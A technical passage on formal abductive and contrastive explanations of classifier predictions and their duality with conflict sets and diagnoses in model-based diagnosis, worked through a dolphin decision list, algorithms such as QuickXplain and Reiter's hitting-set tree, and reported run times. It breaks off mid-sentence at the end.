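As an explanation, the CXp {4} of the circuit tells a user that changing x₄ can make the output 1. The matching kernel diagnosis adds what has to stay fixed: if x₁ and x₃ keep their values, changing x₄ makes the output 1 whatever happens to x₂. Written as feature values, the two kernel diagnoses are

x₁ = 1 ∧ x₂ = 1 and x₁ = 1 ∧ x₃ = 1 ∧ x₄ = 1.

The prime implicants of a Boolean function are the minimal combinations of feature values that guarantee output 1 whatever values the other features take. So with two-valued features, the kernel diagnoses of an instance v with class c are the prime implicants of "the class is not c", with each value recoded as changed or unchanged from v.

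In *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations*, Ignatiev and colleagues define a very similar kind of explanation. It consists of a set of features to change, their new values, and a set of features to keep (the "support"). The remaining features are free, and the class differs from c whatever values they take. For the circuit, changing x₂ to 1 has the support {1}, and changing x₄ to 1 has the support {1, 3}. These two explanations reproduce both kernel diagnoses.

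Every CXp extends to such an explanation. Given a witness y for the CXp, any AXp of y must include every feature in the CXp. If it left one out, that feature could return to its old value without undoing the change of class, and the CXp would not have been minimal. The other features in the AXp have the same values in y as in v, and they form the support.

The number of features that must stay fixed depends heavily on the model. The study covered explanations of 3,755 predictions by tree-based classifiers and 3,755 by small neural networks. About two features had to change in either case. The trees also required an average of 8 others to stay fixed, which left 58 per cent of all features free. The networks required an average of 21 to stay fixed, which left 17 per cent free. For 22 per cent of the networks' predictions, no feature was free, so the guarantee held for only a single input.

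The match with kernel diagnoses depends on features having two values. For the dolphin, Ab(2) ∧ Ab(4) is a kernel diagnosis, but changing teeth and length does not guarantee class 0, since an animal with few teeth and length code 0 is still a dolphin. An "abnormal" length can be either of two other values, and the classifier treats them differently.

*A Generalized Minimal Hitting-Set Algorithm to Handle Diagnosis with Behavioral Modes* (Nyberg) remedies this by giving each component several modes, so a sensor may be fault-free, biased, wrongly scaled or faulty in some unknown way. The algorithm writes diagnoses as conjunctions such as "sensor 1 has an unknown fault and sensor 2 has a bias or an unknown fault". If we treat every value of a feature as a mode, the dolphin's change becomes "x₂ is 0 and x₄ is 1", which does guarantee class 0.

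What kernel diagnoses contribute to explanation in general is still unsettled. Bertossi lists their meaning for actual causes among the questions for further work.

### Feature combinations that cannot occur

The extra rule about the dolphin's length, Ab(4) → x₄ = 0, describes a fault but also excludes length 1, since a normal length is 2 and an abnormal one is now 0. One can also state such limits directly, without mentioning Ab, using an input constraint φ that is true of the points that can occur and false of the others. When φ is added to SD, an AXp has to guarantee the class only at points that satisfy φ, and the witness for a CXp must satisfy φ.

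Suppose that no animal has both gills and many teeth, which removes six of the 24 points. An animal with many teeth now has no gills, so x₂ = 1 alone guarantees that the list predicts "dolphin". Giving the animal gills is no longer enough to change the class, because its teeth have to change as well.

| | AXps | CXps |
|---|---|---|
| no constraint | {1, 2}, {1, 4} | {1}, {2, 4} |
| no animal with gills and many teeth | {2}, {1, 4} | {1, 2}, {2, 4} |

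In each row, the sets on one side are the minimal hitting sets of those on the other. This duality holds with or without φ because Reiter's theorem applies to every system description. *Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True* (Yu, Ignatiev and colleagues, 2022) states the result for classifiers on the condition that v satisfies φ. The duality doesn't depend on this condition, but without it a set of features could count as an AXp merely because no input that satisfies φ has those values.

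Adding a statement φ to SD cannot remove a contradiction, so every conflict set remains a conflict set, though it may stop being minimal. Every old AXp therefore contains a new one. Every new CXp contains an old one, because any point that satisfies φ was already available before φ was added.

The converses do not hold. Yu and colleagues consider a majority vote over three binary features a, b and c, at the point (1, 1, 0). Without constraints, the only AXp is {a, b}. If a constraint requires a and b to be 1 whenever c is 0, then c = 0 guarantees a majority of 1s, so {c} is an AXp even though c is the only feature whose value differs from the outcome.

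The researchers obtained their constraints by searching each training set for short if-then rules without exceptions, such as "a husband is married". On held-out data, the rules were more than 99 per cent accurate on average. For a decision list that predicts incomes from census records, the constraints reduced the smallest AXps from 7.5 features to 3.7 on average and enlarged the smallest CXps from 1.0 to 1.6. Boosted trees and neural networks on the same data showed the same pattern.

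The smaller CXps could be misleading, so larger ones are not necessarily worse. In one example from the paper, a separated man with the family status "not in family" has a low predicted income, and a reader could take the CXp {marital status} to mean that marriage alone would raise it. Under a constraint that men "not in family" are always separated, the CXp also includes the family status.

However, each guarantee now depends on the constraints. A learned rule may be false for the next person, and then an AXp that relied on it guarantees nothing. Yu and colleagues therefore also try dropping each rule in turn to find which ones an AXp needs, so that a user can inspect them.

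### Redundant explanations and coverage

Constraints can also add explanations that nobody wants. Take the original feature space again and suppose this time that an animal with a beak never has gills. The dolphin has a beak, so the beak can now stand in for the absence of gills, and the number of AXps doubles:

{1, 2}, {1, 4}, {2, 3} and {3, 4}.

No rule in the list tests feature 3. The last two sets guarantee the class only because the beak implies something the list does test.

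Cooper and Amgoud identified this problem in *Abductive Explanations of Classifiers under Constraints* (2023). In one of their examples, a classifier accepts anyone who is a woman or pregnant. For a pregnant woman, "woman" and "pregnant" are both AXps, but the second is redundant because every pregnant person in the constrained feature space is a woman. The number of such redundant AXps can grow exponentially. Suppose a classifier outputs the value of feature 21, and a constraint makes that feature 1 exactly when at least ten of the other twenty features are 1. If all features are 1, any ten of the twenty form an AXp, which gives 184,756 AXps in addition to the obvious one, {21}.

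Cooper and Amgoud's solution is to compare explanations by coverage, the set of possible points that share an explanation's values. A weak AXp qualifies only if no other weak AXp of the same instance has a coverage that strictly contains its own. Subset-minimality then removes any unnecessary features from those that qualify. In the dolphin's case, {2, 3} covers three of the six possible animals that {1, 2} covers, and {3, 4} covers two of the four that {1, 4} covers. Neither {1, 2} nor {1, 4} covers everything that the other does, so both remain. In the example with 21 features, only {21} remains. If two explanations cover exactly the same points, they suggest showing just one of them.

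However, selecting AXps by coverage breaks their duality with CXps. With the constraint on beaks, the dolphin's CXps are {1, 3} and {2, 4}, because an animal that acquires gills must also lose its beak. The minimal hitting sets of the two remaining AXps are {1} and {2, 4}, and {1} is not a CXp because changing feature 1 alone gives an animal that cannot occur. The discarded AXps, {2, 3} and {3, 4}, may be poor explanations, but they are minimal conflict sets, so a program that derives CXps from AXps has to keep them and apply the coverage test only afterwards.

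The test is also computationally hard. Checking a weak AXp is already co-NP-complete, and Cooper and Amgoud prove that checking coverage is complete for Π₂ᵖ, which researchers believe is a harder class. Checking coverage requires finding, for every rival explanation, either a point where the rival fails or evidence that its coverage is not strictly larger. They also offer a version that needs less computation because it uses only a sample of points, but its explanations may be false outside the sample.

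### Asking for one particular class

So far Obs has only required that the class not be c. A user who wants a particular alternative d can replace Obs with κ(x) = d. The diagnoses are then the sets of features that, if free to change, allow class d. A conflict set is a set of features whose values in v guarantee that the class is not d. With two classes, "not d" means c, so the diagnoses and conflict sets are the same as before.

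Adding a third class shows the difference. The first rule of the dolphin list now predicts 2 ("fish") and the other rules are unchanged, so class 0 now means "neither fish nor dolphin". The instance is still v = (0, 1, 1, 2), with no constraints.

| Observation | Minimal diagnoses | Minimal conflict sets | What each conflict set guarantees |
|---|---|---|---|
| κ(x) ≠ 1 | {1}, {2, 4} | {1, 2}, {1, 4} | a dolphin |
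| κ(x) = 2 | {1} | {1} | not a fish |
| κ(x) = 0 | {2, 4} | {2}, {4} | not class 0 |

Each row satisfies the hitting-set duality, but in the last row the partners of {2, 4} are {2} and {4}, and neither is an AXp for "dolphin". Having many teeth rules out class 0, because only animals with few teeth reach the third rule, but an animal with many teeth may still be a fish.

A targeted change can also be larger than any CXp. For the fish (1, 0, 1, 1), the only CXp is {1}, because without gills it falls into class 0. Making it a dolphin also requires changing its teeth or its length, so the minimal diagnoses for class 1 are {1, 2} and {1, 4}.

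Guaranteeing a particular class may require fixing more features than guaranteeing only that the class changes. If the dolphin's teeth change to few and its length code to 1, it stops being a dolphin whether or not it has gills. To guarantee class 0, the absence of gills must also stay fixed, or the animal could be a fish. The support, in Ignatiev and colleagues' terms, grows from the empty set to {1}.

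The table explains a restriction in Ignatiev and colleagues' 2020 paper on duality. They distinguish basic contrastive explanations, which require only a different class, from targeted ones, and note without giving a reason that their theorem applies only to the basic kind. The theorem pairs contrastive explanations with AXps for c, and this pairing is correct only if the observation is "not c". For a target d, Reiter's theorem still gives a duality between the targeted explanations and the sets that guarantee "not d".

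We can recover the AXps from these sets. A set of features guarantees class c exactly when it rules out every other class, so it must be a conflict set for each target. In the example, it must contain feature 1 to rule out fish and feature 2 or 4 to rule out class 0, which gives {1, 2} and {1, 4} again.

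## Computing the conflict sets and diagnoses of a prediction

A program finds AXps and CXps through consistency checks, whatever the fault model or target class. With four features, it could check all sixteen sets of features. An image of 784 pixels has 2⁷⁸⁴ sets, so the program has to choose the few worth checking. If the statements in a check are consistent, the solver also returns a point that satisfies them, which helps with this choice.

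### One abductive explanation by deletion

The solver needs the classifier in logical form. For the dolphin list, Obs is the formula x₁ = 1 ∨ (x₂ = 0 ∧ x₄ = 1) from the reduction. Marques-Silva writes it with one true-or-false variable for each of the first three features and three for length, exactly one of which is true.

This formula stays the same throughout the search. Only the list of features assumed to be normal changes from one check to the next.

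Deletion starts with the assumptions that all features are normal, which always form a conflict set, and withdraws each assumption in turn. If the remaining assumptions still contradict Obs, it leaves the assumption out permanently. Otherwise, it restores the assumption. For v = (0, 1, 1, 2), the search runs as follows.

| Feature tried | Features still assumed normal | A point with class 0 | Decision |
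|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 3, 4 | (1, 1, 1, 2) | keep 1 |
| 2 | 1, 3, 4 | none | drop 2 |
| 3 | 1, 4 | none | drop 3 |
| 4 | 1 | (0, 0, 1, 1) | keep 4 |

The result is the AXp {1, 4}. If the program tries the features in the opposite order, it drops 4 and 3, keeps 2 and 1, and returns {1, 2}. The order therefore determines which AXp the user sees, and the output doesn't show that another exists. One pass is enough because the weak notions are monotone.

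If every feature starts out abnormal, the same loop becomes the single-pass search for a minimal diagnosis described earlier, and it finds a CXp. In the order 1, 2, 3, 4, it fixes gills, leaves teeth free, fixes the beak and leaves length free, which gives {2, 4}. The search for an AXp can start from any weak AXp, not only the full set. A program can therefore begin with a smaller set that another explanation tool suggests, after checking that this set guarantees the class. Marques-Silva traces deletion back to the computer scientist Leslie Valiant and mentions a view that it was already implicit in nineteenth-century work.

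### Discarding half the features at once

Deletion always takes one check per feature, even if the AXp is tiny. Ulrich Junker's QuickXplain, a method from constraint solving, is designed to discard many features with a single check. *MERGEXPLAIN* (Shchekotykhin, Jannach and Schmitz, 2015) gives a short version of it. The program splits the features into two halves and checks whether the first half is a conflict set. If so, it discards the second half. If not, it keeps the first half fixed while it finds which features from the second are needed, and then finds which from the first are needed.

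For the dolphin, the halves are {1, 2} and {3, 4}. The first check shows that {1, 2} is a conflict set, so features 3 and 4 can both be dropped. Two more checks show that neither {1} nor {2} is a conflict set on its own. The total is three checks, one fewer than deletion needed.

With more features, the difference can be large, and QuickXplain does better when explanations are short compared with the input. Suppose there are 1,024 features and the only AXp is a single feature. QuickXplain halves the candidates ten times, with at most two checks each time, so it needs at most 20 checks after the initial ones, while deletion needs 1,024. But if the AXp contains all 1,024 features, no half is ever superfluous, and QuickXplain makes 2,046 checks, almost twice as many as deletion.

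### Why a contrastive explanation takes fewer checks

Ignatiev and colleagues point out a "stark difference" in the number of checks the two kinds of explanation need. Computing one CXp takes a number of checks that grows with the logarithm of the number of features, while every known method for computing one AXp needs, in the worst case, a number at least proportional to the number of features.

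Binary search can find a CXp with a logarithmic number of checks. The solver first searches for a point with class 0 that differs from v on at most two features, and finds one. It then searches with a limit of one feature and returns (1, 1, 1, 2). A point of another class must differ from v on at least one feature, so {1} is a CXp. Ten such checks would be enough for 784 pixels, but each is harder than an ordinary check because the solver must also count the changes.

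This method does not work for AXps. To find a small CXp, the solver only needs to find one point of another class that agrees with v on most features, because the features on which they differ contain a CXp. To find a small AXp, it needs a small set of features such that no point of another class agrees with v on all of them. A single consistency check can verify this for one given set, but it can't also search through the sets.

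Listing all explanations is lopsided in the same way. A program can list CXps directly: find one, add the condition that at least one of its features keeps its old value, and repeat until no point is left. After {1} and {2, 4}, the conditions for the dolphin are "x₁ = 0" and "x₂ = 1 or x₄ = 2", and no point with class 0 satisfies both. For AXps, Ignatiev and colleagues knew of no direct method of this sort for classifiers in general. A program has to obtain them by way of the CXps. (Some classifiers are exceptions. For naive Bayes classifiers, which multiply a separate probability for each feature, Marques-Silva reports a method that lists AXps with only a polynomial delay between one and the next.)

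### Reiter's hitting-set tree

Reiter's 1987 method goes the other way, from conflict sets to diagnoses. Every diagnosis must contain a member of every conflict set, so the program takes one conflict set and opens a branch for each of its members. At the end of each branch, it assumes that all features outside the path are normal. If this contradicts Obs, the program extracts a new conflict set, by deletion or QuickXplain, and branches on its members. Otherwise, the features on the path form a diagnosis.

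Suppose the first extraction for the dolphin returns {1, 2}. The root then has two branches, and the program works through the tree level by level.

| Path from the root | Features assumed normal | Result |
|---|---|---|
| none (the root) | 1, 2, 3, 4 | conflict set {1, 2} |
| 1 | 2, 3, 4 | diagnosis {1} |
| 2 | 1, 3, 4 | conflict set {1, 4} |
| 2, then 1 | no check | closed, because it contains {1} |
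| 2, then 4 | 1, 3 | diagnosis {2, 4} |

Closing the branch avoids a check on the path {2, 1}, which would give a diagnosis but not a minimal one, since {1} is a diagnosis by itself. The program finishes each level before it starts the next, so it finds the smallest diagnoses first. It can also skip an extraction when a conflict set it has already found shares no feature with the current path, since it can use that set as the new label.

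The finished tree has both AXps among its labels because, by the duality theorem, every minimal conflict set must occur in a complete tree if each extracted conflict set is minimal. Shchekotykhin and colleagues likewise observe that to find all minimal diagnoses, a program must also determine all minimal conflict sets.

The tree uses a lot of memory because the program stores every open path. *Sound, Complete, Linear-Space, Best-First Diagnosis Search* describes a variant that discards most of the tree and rebuilds parts of it when necessary. On real diagnosis problems, the variant used up to 98 per cent less memory, and in most cases its running time increased moderately or not at all.

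### The pruning rule that lost a diagnosis

Reiter did not require the conflict sets in the tree to be minimal. A solver may return {a, b} first and the smaller conflict set {b} later. The branch for a is then unnecessary, so Reiter's pruning rule removes it and everything below it. Greiner and colleagues found that this pruning can delete a minimal diagnosis.

Their example has the conflict sets {a, b}, {b, c}, {a, c}, {b, d} and {b}. The minimal hitting sets are {a, b} and {b, c}. The tree goes wrong in four steps:

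1. The root has the label {a, b}. The path "a, then b" hits every set, so the program records {a, b}.
2. The path "b, then a" leads to the same set, so the program closes it as a duplicate. The path "b, then c" gives {b, c}.
3. The path "a, then c, then d" misses only {b}, which now appears as a label for the first time.
4. Since {b} is a proper subset of the root's label, the rule removes the root's branch for a. The record of {a, b} was on that branch.

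The program had closed the duplicate because the original existed, and then it removed the original. Only {b, c} is left.

Greiner and colleagues' repair is to have the paths "a, then b" and "b, then a" lead to one shared node, which makes the structure a directed acyclic graph instead of a tree. When the algorithm removes the root's branch for a, the shared node stays because the branch for b still leads to it. The algorithm must also relabel the root with the smaller set {b}, a step that Reiter discusses in his text but leaves out of his algorithm. Without this step, if the sets are {a, b}, {a} and {b}, the algorithm would remove the root's branch for a because of {b} and its branch for b because of {a}, leaving no hitting set.

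A program that explains predictions can avoid the problem by shrinking each conflict set to an AXp before using it as a label. No label is then a proper subset of another, so the pruning rule never applies. The repair matters for programs that use the first contradictory set the solver returns.

### Listing both kinds of explanation together

A program could list all CXps first and then derive the AXps from them. But the number of CXps can grow exponentially with the number of features, and the user might never see a single AXp. In 2020 Ignatiev and colleagues therefore adapted a method from the study of inconsistent formulas that finds both kinds in one run. It repeats three steps:

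1. Propose a minimal hitting set of the CXps found so far that does not contain any AXp found so far. If there is none, stop.
2. Check whether the proposed features guarantee the class.
3. If they do, record them as an AXp. If not, the solver has returned a point of another class, and the program shrinks the set of features that changed to a new CXp.

The dolphin takes four proposals.

| CXps known | Proposed set | A point with class 0 | New explanation |
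|---|---|---|---|
| none | ∅ | (1, 1, 1, 2) | CXp {1} |
| {1} | {1} | (0, 0, 1, 1) | CXp {2, 4} |
| {1}, {2, 4} | {1, 2} | none | AXp {1, 2} |
| {1}, {2, 4} | {1, 4} | none | AXp {1, 4} |

Any further hitting set must contain feature 1 and either 2 or 4, so it would contain one of the two AXps. The program therefore stops after six checks, including the two extra checks that show {2, 4} is minimal.

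A proposal that passes the check is already an AXp, so the program does not need to shrink it. The proposal contains some AXp, which hits all the known CXps by the duality theorem. Since the proposal is a minimal hitting set of those CXps, it must equal that AXp. The list of AXps is complete when the program stops, because a missing AXp would hit every known CXp without containing a recorded AXp, and the program could still propose a hitting set inside it. If the program always proposes a hitting set with as few features as possible, the first AXp it records is one of the smallest.

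Reiter's tree builds candidate diagnoses from conflict sets, whereas this algorithm builds candidate conflict sets from diagnoses. Marques-Silva's survey describes a more symmetrical version, which picks any set of features not ruled out by the AXps and CXps already found. If fixing those features guarantees the class, this version deletes features from the set until an AXp remains. Otherwise, it reduces the set's complement to a CXp in the same way. It can produce an AXp at the first step. On the survey's tic-tac-toe tree, it finds the only AXp first if it starts with all features fixed, and last if it starts with none fixed.

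### Run times in 2020

Ignatiev and colleagues tested the joint method on boosted trees, which add up the scores of many small decision trees. Their models had 50 trees per class, each of depth 3. The program listed all AXps and all CXps for each of the 17,811 instances in six datasets. The table gives averages per instance.

| Dataset | Checks | Seconds | AXps | CXps | Features per AXp | Features per CXp |
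|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | 88.4 | 1.4 | 9.4 | 11.9 | 5.3 | 2.4 |
| Lending (bad loans) | 15.8 | 0.1 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 1.4 |
| Recidivism | 157.4 | 1.0 | 16.4 | 21.1 | 6.4 | 2.6 |
| Compas (reoffending) | 27.3 | 0.1 | 2.5 | 4.6 | 3.8 | 1.5 |
| German (credit) | 748.2 | 16.9 | 59.2 | 66.8 | 7.5 | 3.6 |
| Spambase (email) | 75.2 | 2.9 | 8.1 | 10.6 | 4.6 | 2.3 |

The program made about four checks per explanation on five of the datasets and about six on German, so the number of checks depends mostly on how many explanations there are. Some instances were much harder than average. One German instance took 7,829 checks, and the slowest took 193 seconds. For Spambase, the researchers had to keep only ten words per email to make the task manageable. These models are small, and the results show that complete lists are feasible for tables with a modest number of columns.

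For images, which had 784 pixels as features, the researchers listed only the first 2,000 CXps of each image, smallest first. One of their classifiers, with 100 trees of depth 6, had to distinguish real handwritten digits from computer-generated ones. For one real "6", many single pixels near the edge were CXps, meaning that a change to any one of them would flip the prediction. This happened because some of the computer-generated digits had defective grey pixels along the edge. Even an incomplete list of CXps gives partial information about the AXps, since every AXp must contain each feature that is a CXp by itself.

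### Larger models and cheaper checks

How well these methods scale depends on both the number of checks and the time each check takes. According to Marques-Silva's survey, by 2022 solvers could compute explanations for random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees. These forests had thousands of nodes, a typical size in practice at the time. For neural networks the limit was a few tens of neurons, because the solver has to account for every neuron's switching point.

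The computation is easier for some other models. A linear support vector classifier compares a weighted sum of the features with a threshold, so each check is a linear program, which can be solved in polynomial time. *Generalizing Logic-based Explanations for Machine Learning Classifiers via Optimization* (2026) notes that finding one AXp then takes a number of solver calls proportional to the number of features, so the total time is also polynomial. A single decision tree is easier still. Each path to another class requires a certain set of features to change, and the minimal sets among these are all the CXps. In the discussion-forum example, the two paths that end in "skips" give the two CXps.

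*Efficient and Rigorous Model-Agnostic Explanations* (Marques-Silva, Lefebre-Lobaina and Martinez, 2025) replaces the feature space with a sample, a table of inputs and their predicted classes. An AXp must guarantee the class only for the inputs in the table, and a CXp must lead to one of them. A consistency check becomes a search through the rows, which needs no solver. The size of the model no longer matters, and its owner does not have to reveal how it works.

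Suppose the sample for the dolphin contains three animals of class 0. For each animal, the features on which it differs from v form a weak CXp.

| Animal | Features that differ from v |
|---|---|
| (1, 1, 0, 2) | 1, 3 |
| (0, 0, 1, 1) | 2, 4 |
| (1, 0, 1, 2) | 1, 2 |

None of the three sets contains another, so all are CXps relative to the sample. To find an AXp, the program counts, for each row, how many of the features still fixed distinguish that animal from v. At the start every count is 2. Freeing feature 1 lowers two counts to 1, which is acceptable. Freeing feature 2 as well would lower the last row's count to 0, and the guarantee would fail, so feature 2 stays fixed. Feature 3 also stays fixed, because freeing it would lower the first row's count to 0. Feature 4 can be freed. The AXp is therefore {2, 3}, which stands for many teeth and a beak.

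This explanation is wrong for the full feature space, where an animal with many teeth and a beak may have gills. No rule tests the beak, which entered the explanation because the only sampled animal with gills and many teeth lacked one. Marques-Silva and colleagues call sample-based AXps optimistic and sample-based CXps pessimistic, because as the sample grows, an AXp may need more features, while a CXp may lose some. Here {1, 3} would shrink to {1} if (1, 1, 1, 2) were added to the table.

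With m features and n rows, finding one AXp takes time proportional to mn, compared with m²n for an earlier method by Cooper and Amgoud. For 100 features and a million rows, that is about 100 million steps instead of 10 billion. Listing all CXps takes time proportional to mn² because the program compares the rows with one another, so a million rows would already take a long time. There are never more CXps than rows, but the number of AXps can still be exponential. If the CXps are {1, 2}, {3, 4}, {5, 6}, ..., each AXp contains one feature from each pair, so 50 pairs give 2⁵⁰ AXps. Finding a smallest AXp is NP-hard even for samples, where each check is fast.

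### Would diagnosis solvers do better?

A limited literature search found no published comparison of the kind Marques-Silva suggested in 2022, in which diagnosis programs are applied to explanation problems. Diagnosis research has meanwhile focused on its own applications; *Model-Based Diagnosis with Multiple Observations* (2025), for instance, is about C programs and Boolean circuits. The likely results of such a comparison can only be inferred from how the solvers work.

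Some of these algorithms would run without modification. Rodler (2022), in *How should I compute my candidates?*, classifies more than thirty diagnosis algorithms. Reiter's tree, Greiner and colleagues' graph, and FastDiag count as generally applicable, meaning they accept any problem in Reiter's form and use the solver only for consistency checks. FastDiag finds diagnoses without computing conflict sets. Three others are restricted to circuits, including a 2014 method that translates the whole diagnosis problem into one formula for a solver. Rodler warns that general methods cannot match the speed of those tailored to one kind of system.

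The tailored methods would probably lose much of their advantage here. Shchekotykhin and colleagues mention several that exploit a hierarchical or tree-like structure among the components. In a circuit, for example, a group of gates may affect the output only through one last gate. A program can treat the group as a single component, find the diagnoses of the simplified circuit, and examine the group's individual gates only if the group appears in a diagnosis. The SD of the reduction has no such structure because it consists of one statement per feature, and no feature feeds into another.

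Moving κ into SD restores some structure, but how much depends on the classifier. In Bertossi's circuit with four inputs, x₃ and x₄ affect the output only through the and-gate that joins them, so a program could group them. In a typical neural network, every input feeds every neuron in the first layer, so there is nothing to group. The gates or neurons inside κ do not help, since they always work and are not candidates for a diagnosis. Another limitation is that several of the fastest diagnosis methods accept only true-or-false variables. These suffice for decision lists and for random forests that decide by majority vote, but not for boosted trees, which add up real-valued scores.

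The numbers of conflict sets and diagnoses differ too. The circuit c432, one of those that Shchekotykhin and colleagues used, has 162 components. With several faults injected, it had on average 15 minimal conflict sets and 1,069 minimal diagnoses. A program that works from conflict sets to diagnoses does well on such a problem, because it can get many diagnoses after extracting a few conflict sets, which is the slow step. The predictions in the 2020 experiment had nearly as many AXps as CXps, so this approach does not save a comparable amount of work on them.

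Shchekotykhin and colleagues' method, MergeXplain, extends QuickXplain so that one run can return several conflict sets. It splits the components into two halves, searches each half separately, and then looks for conflict sets that span both. In their tests, it shortened the search for the first five diagnoses by 15 to 45 per cent on circuits and by up to 54 per cent on constraint problems and spreadsheets. But it was up to 11 per cent slower when there was only one conflict set to find.

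For the dolphin, MergeXplain finds {1, 2} in the first half of the features and sets feature 1 aside to resolve that conflict. No conflict remains without feature 1, so it returns one AXp, as QuickXplain would. The same can happen whenever a single feature is a CXp, because that feature belongs to every AXp and only one half can contain it. Ignatiev and colleagues report that single-feature CXps were common in their experiments.

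## Where the comparison with a faulty device breaks down

The algorithms above work the same way for gates and for features because they rely only on consistency checks, but their results support different conclusions. A technician who gets the diagnosis {X1} has reason to think that a gate is broken. Someone who gets the CXp {1} for the dolphin learns that gills would have changed the class, but neither the animal nor the classifier is faulty.

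### An observation that nobody made

Every diagnosis problem starts from a contradiction between SD, Obs and the assumption that all components are normal, so at least one of these statements must be false. In the full adder, the digits were actually measured and the description is correct, so at least one normality assumption must be false. In the dolphin's case, all the normality assumptions are true, since the animal has no gills, many teeth, a beak and the greatest length. The false statement is the observation κ(x) ≠ 1, because the classifier did output 1.

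Bertossi deals with this by treating the output as "something unexpected" and the inputs as possibly faulty. But "faulty" means very little here, because an abnormal feature is only one that the solver may vary, whereas a broken gate physically differs from a working one.

The best reply is that Reiter's definitions don't require Obs to be true, and that diagnosis is already used in cases where Obs doesn't describe what happened. When programmers use diagnosis to debug software, SD is often the program as written and Obs is the output it should have produced. A refused loan applicant who thinks the bank should have said yes is in a similar position. However, the programmer has a specification that shows the actual output is wrong. The reduction doesn't need such a standard, and it finds diagnoses for correct predictions as readily as for mistaken ones.

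The observation can be made true, as in Bertossi's database example, where Obs is the fact that a query has the answer yes. But the description then contains the odd claim that normal entries never combine to produce that answer. As in the adder, the false statement is a normality assumption, but here an entry counts as abnormal because it contributes to a correct answer.

### When the conflict set is the answer

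De Kleer and Williams divide diagnosis into two stages, first finding the minimal conflict sets and then building the diagnoses from them. A technician can replace the parts in a diagnosis without seeing a conflict set, and from {X1, X2} alone she would know only that at least one of the two gates is broken. In explanation, the conflict set {1, 2} is already a complete answer to "why a dolphin?". The members of a device's conflict set are suspected of being faulty, whereas the recorded values of the features in an AXp are taken as given and are enough to guarantee the class.

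This affects which parts of a diagnosis program are useful. For repair, de Kleer and Williams recommend a search that produces the most probable diagnoses first and stops when their probability falls to, say, a tenth of the highest. Conflict sets matter only if they help that search. A user who asks a single "why" question needs only one minimal conflict set and no hitting sets.

Still, both kinds of set are useful in both fields. A conflict set shows a technician why the device must be faulty. If M1, M2 and A1 were all working, the first output would have been 12 instead of 10. An applicant who wants a different decision needs a CXp. The right set depends on the question, so this difference is less serious than the false observation.

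### One true diagnosis among several

At any moment a device has exactly one set of broken parts, and its diagnoses, which Reiter calls "competing", are hypotheses about which parts those are. Engineers rank the diagnoses by probability and take measurements to decide between them.

De Kleer and Williams start from the probability pᵢ that component i is broken. If components fail independently, the probability that Δ is exactly the set of broken parts is

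P(Δ) = ∏ᵢ∈Δ pᵢ × ∏ᵢ∉Δ (1 − pᵢ).

Each measurement eliminates the sets that contradict it, and the program rescales the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1. (The full method also gives less weight to sets that predict no particular value for the measurement. The authors say that leaving this out rarely matters in practice.)

The example device has three multipliers, which should each output 6, and two adders, which should each output 12. Each part has a 0.01 probability of being broken. The program isn't given the actual faults. Multiplier M2 outputs 4 and adder A2 adds 2 too many, so the two errors cancel at the second output.

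| Latest measurement | Most probable sets of broken parts |
|---|---|
| none | no fault: 0.951 |
| A1 outputs 10 | {A1}, {M1}, {M2}: 0.323 each |
| A2 outputs 12 | {A1}, {M1}: 0.478 each |
| M1 outputs 6 | {A1}: 0.942 |
| M2 outputs 4 | {M2, A2}, {M2, M3}: 0.488 each |
| M3 outputs 6 | {M2, A2}: 0.970 |

The program also chooses what to measure. It uses entropy,

H = −Σ P(Δ) log P(Δ),

which is high when many sets are about equally probable and zero when one is certain. The best measurement is the one after which the expected entropy is lowest. Once both outputs are known, {A1} predicts that M1 outputs 6 and {M1} predicts 4, so measuring M1 will separate them. Both predict 6 from M2, so measuring M2 would probably separate nothing. On the authors' cost scale, where 1 means no expected gain and lower is better, M1 scores 0.28, M2 0.94 and M3 0.97.

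After the fourth row, the program gave a 94 per cent probability that A1 was faulty, but A1 was working perfectly. De Kleer and Williams suggest stopping at a probability of about 0.9 unless a misdiagnosis would have serious consequences. A technician who followed that advice here would have replaced a good part instead of taking the one further measurement that showed the diagnosis was wrong.

Measurements do not always shorten the list of diagnoses. Reiter proves that a measurement keeps every diagnosis that predicted its result and rejects every diagnosis that predicted otherwise, but new, larger diagnoses may appear. When only the two outputs are known, the four minimal diagnoses predict that M2 outputs 4 or 6. A measurement of 5 would reject all four and produce four new minimal diagnoses with three parts each.

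Later work keeps the same aim. In *A Generally Applicable, Highly Scalable Measurement Computation and Optimization Approach*, Rodler, Schmid and Schekotihin (2017) present a method that chooses each query by the expected number of further queries and the cost of answering it. A query may be a probe in a circuit, a software test or a question to an expert. The method can continue until a single diagnosis is left, which they call the actual diagnosis.

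### Contrastive explanations are true together

A prediction has no actual diagnosis in this sense. The dolphin's CXps are {1} and {2, 4}. Both are correct, because κ assigns class 0 to both (1, 1, 1, 2) and (0, 0, 1, 1), and neither CXp makes the other less likely.

The difference appears when we treat the animal's record as a series of measurements. The diagnosis {1} predicts x₁ = 1, since the other features are normal and the class must change. The diagnosis {2, 4} predicts x₂ = 0 and x₄ = 1. Adding the true statement x₁ = 0 to Obs rules out {1}, and adding x₂ = 1 also rules out {2, 4}. No point now satisfies both SD and Obs, so no diagnosis is left. True measurements of a device lead towards the actual diagnosis, but here they eliminate every diagnosis because the original observation was false.

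Adding x₁ = 0 alone makes sense if the question is what could change the class of an animal without gills. But that is a new question, and {1} is still a correct answer to the original one.

Suppose, though, that a biologist knows the animal is not a dolphin, trusts the decision list, and suspects an error in the record. The observation κ(x) ≠ 1 is then true of the real animal, {1} and {2, 4} are competing explanations of which entries are wrong, and checking the gills again is a measurement. If each entry has a 1% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, an error in gills alone has 99 times the prior probability of errors in exactly teeth and length. De Kleer and Williams's method applies in full, with the same formulas as before, but it diagnoses the record.

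More runs of the classifier can also shrink a CXp that a program computed from a sample. But in that case the runs correct a mistake about κ rather than decide between two correct CXps.

### Ranking without fault probabilities

A user with forty CXps still needs a way to choose among them. Bertossi (2023), in *Attribution-Scores and Causal Counterfactuals as Explanations in Artificial Intelligence*, notes that we can apply various preference criteria to diagnoses. The simplest is to prefer smaller sets, which puts {1} before {2, 4}. For an applicant, the difficulty of each change usually matters more, since they may be able to pay off a debt but cannot become younger. We can give each feature a weight wᵢ for how hard it is to change and look for the CXp with the lowest total weight.

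A program that finds the most probable diagnosis can do this without modification. Dividing P(Δ) by the probability that nothing is broken leaves the product of pᵢ/(1 − pᵢ) over the members of Δ. The most probable diagnosis is therefore the one that minimises

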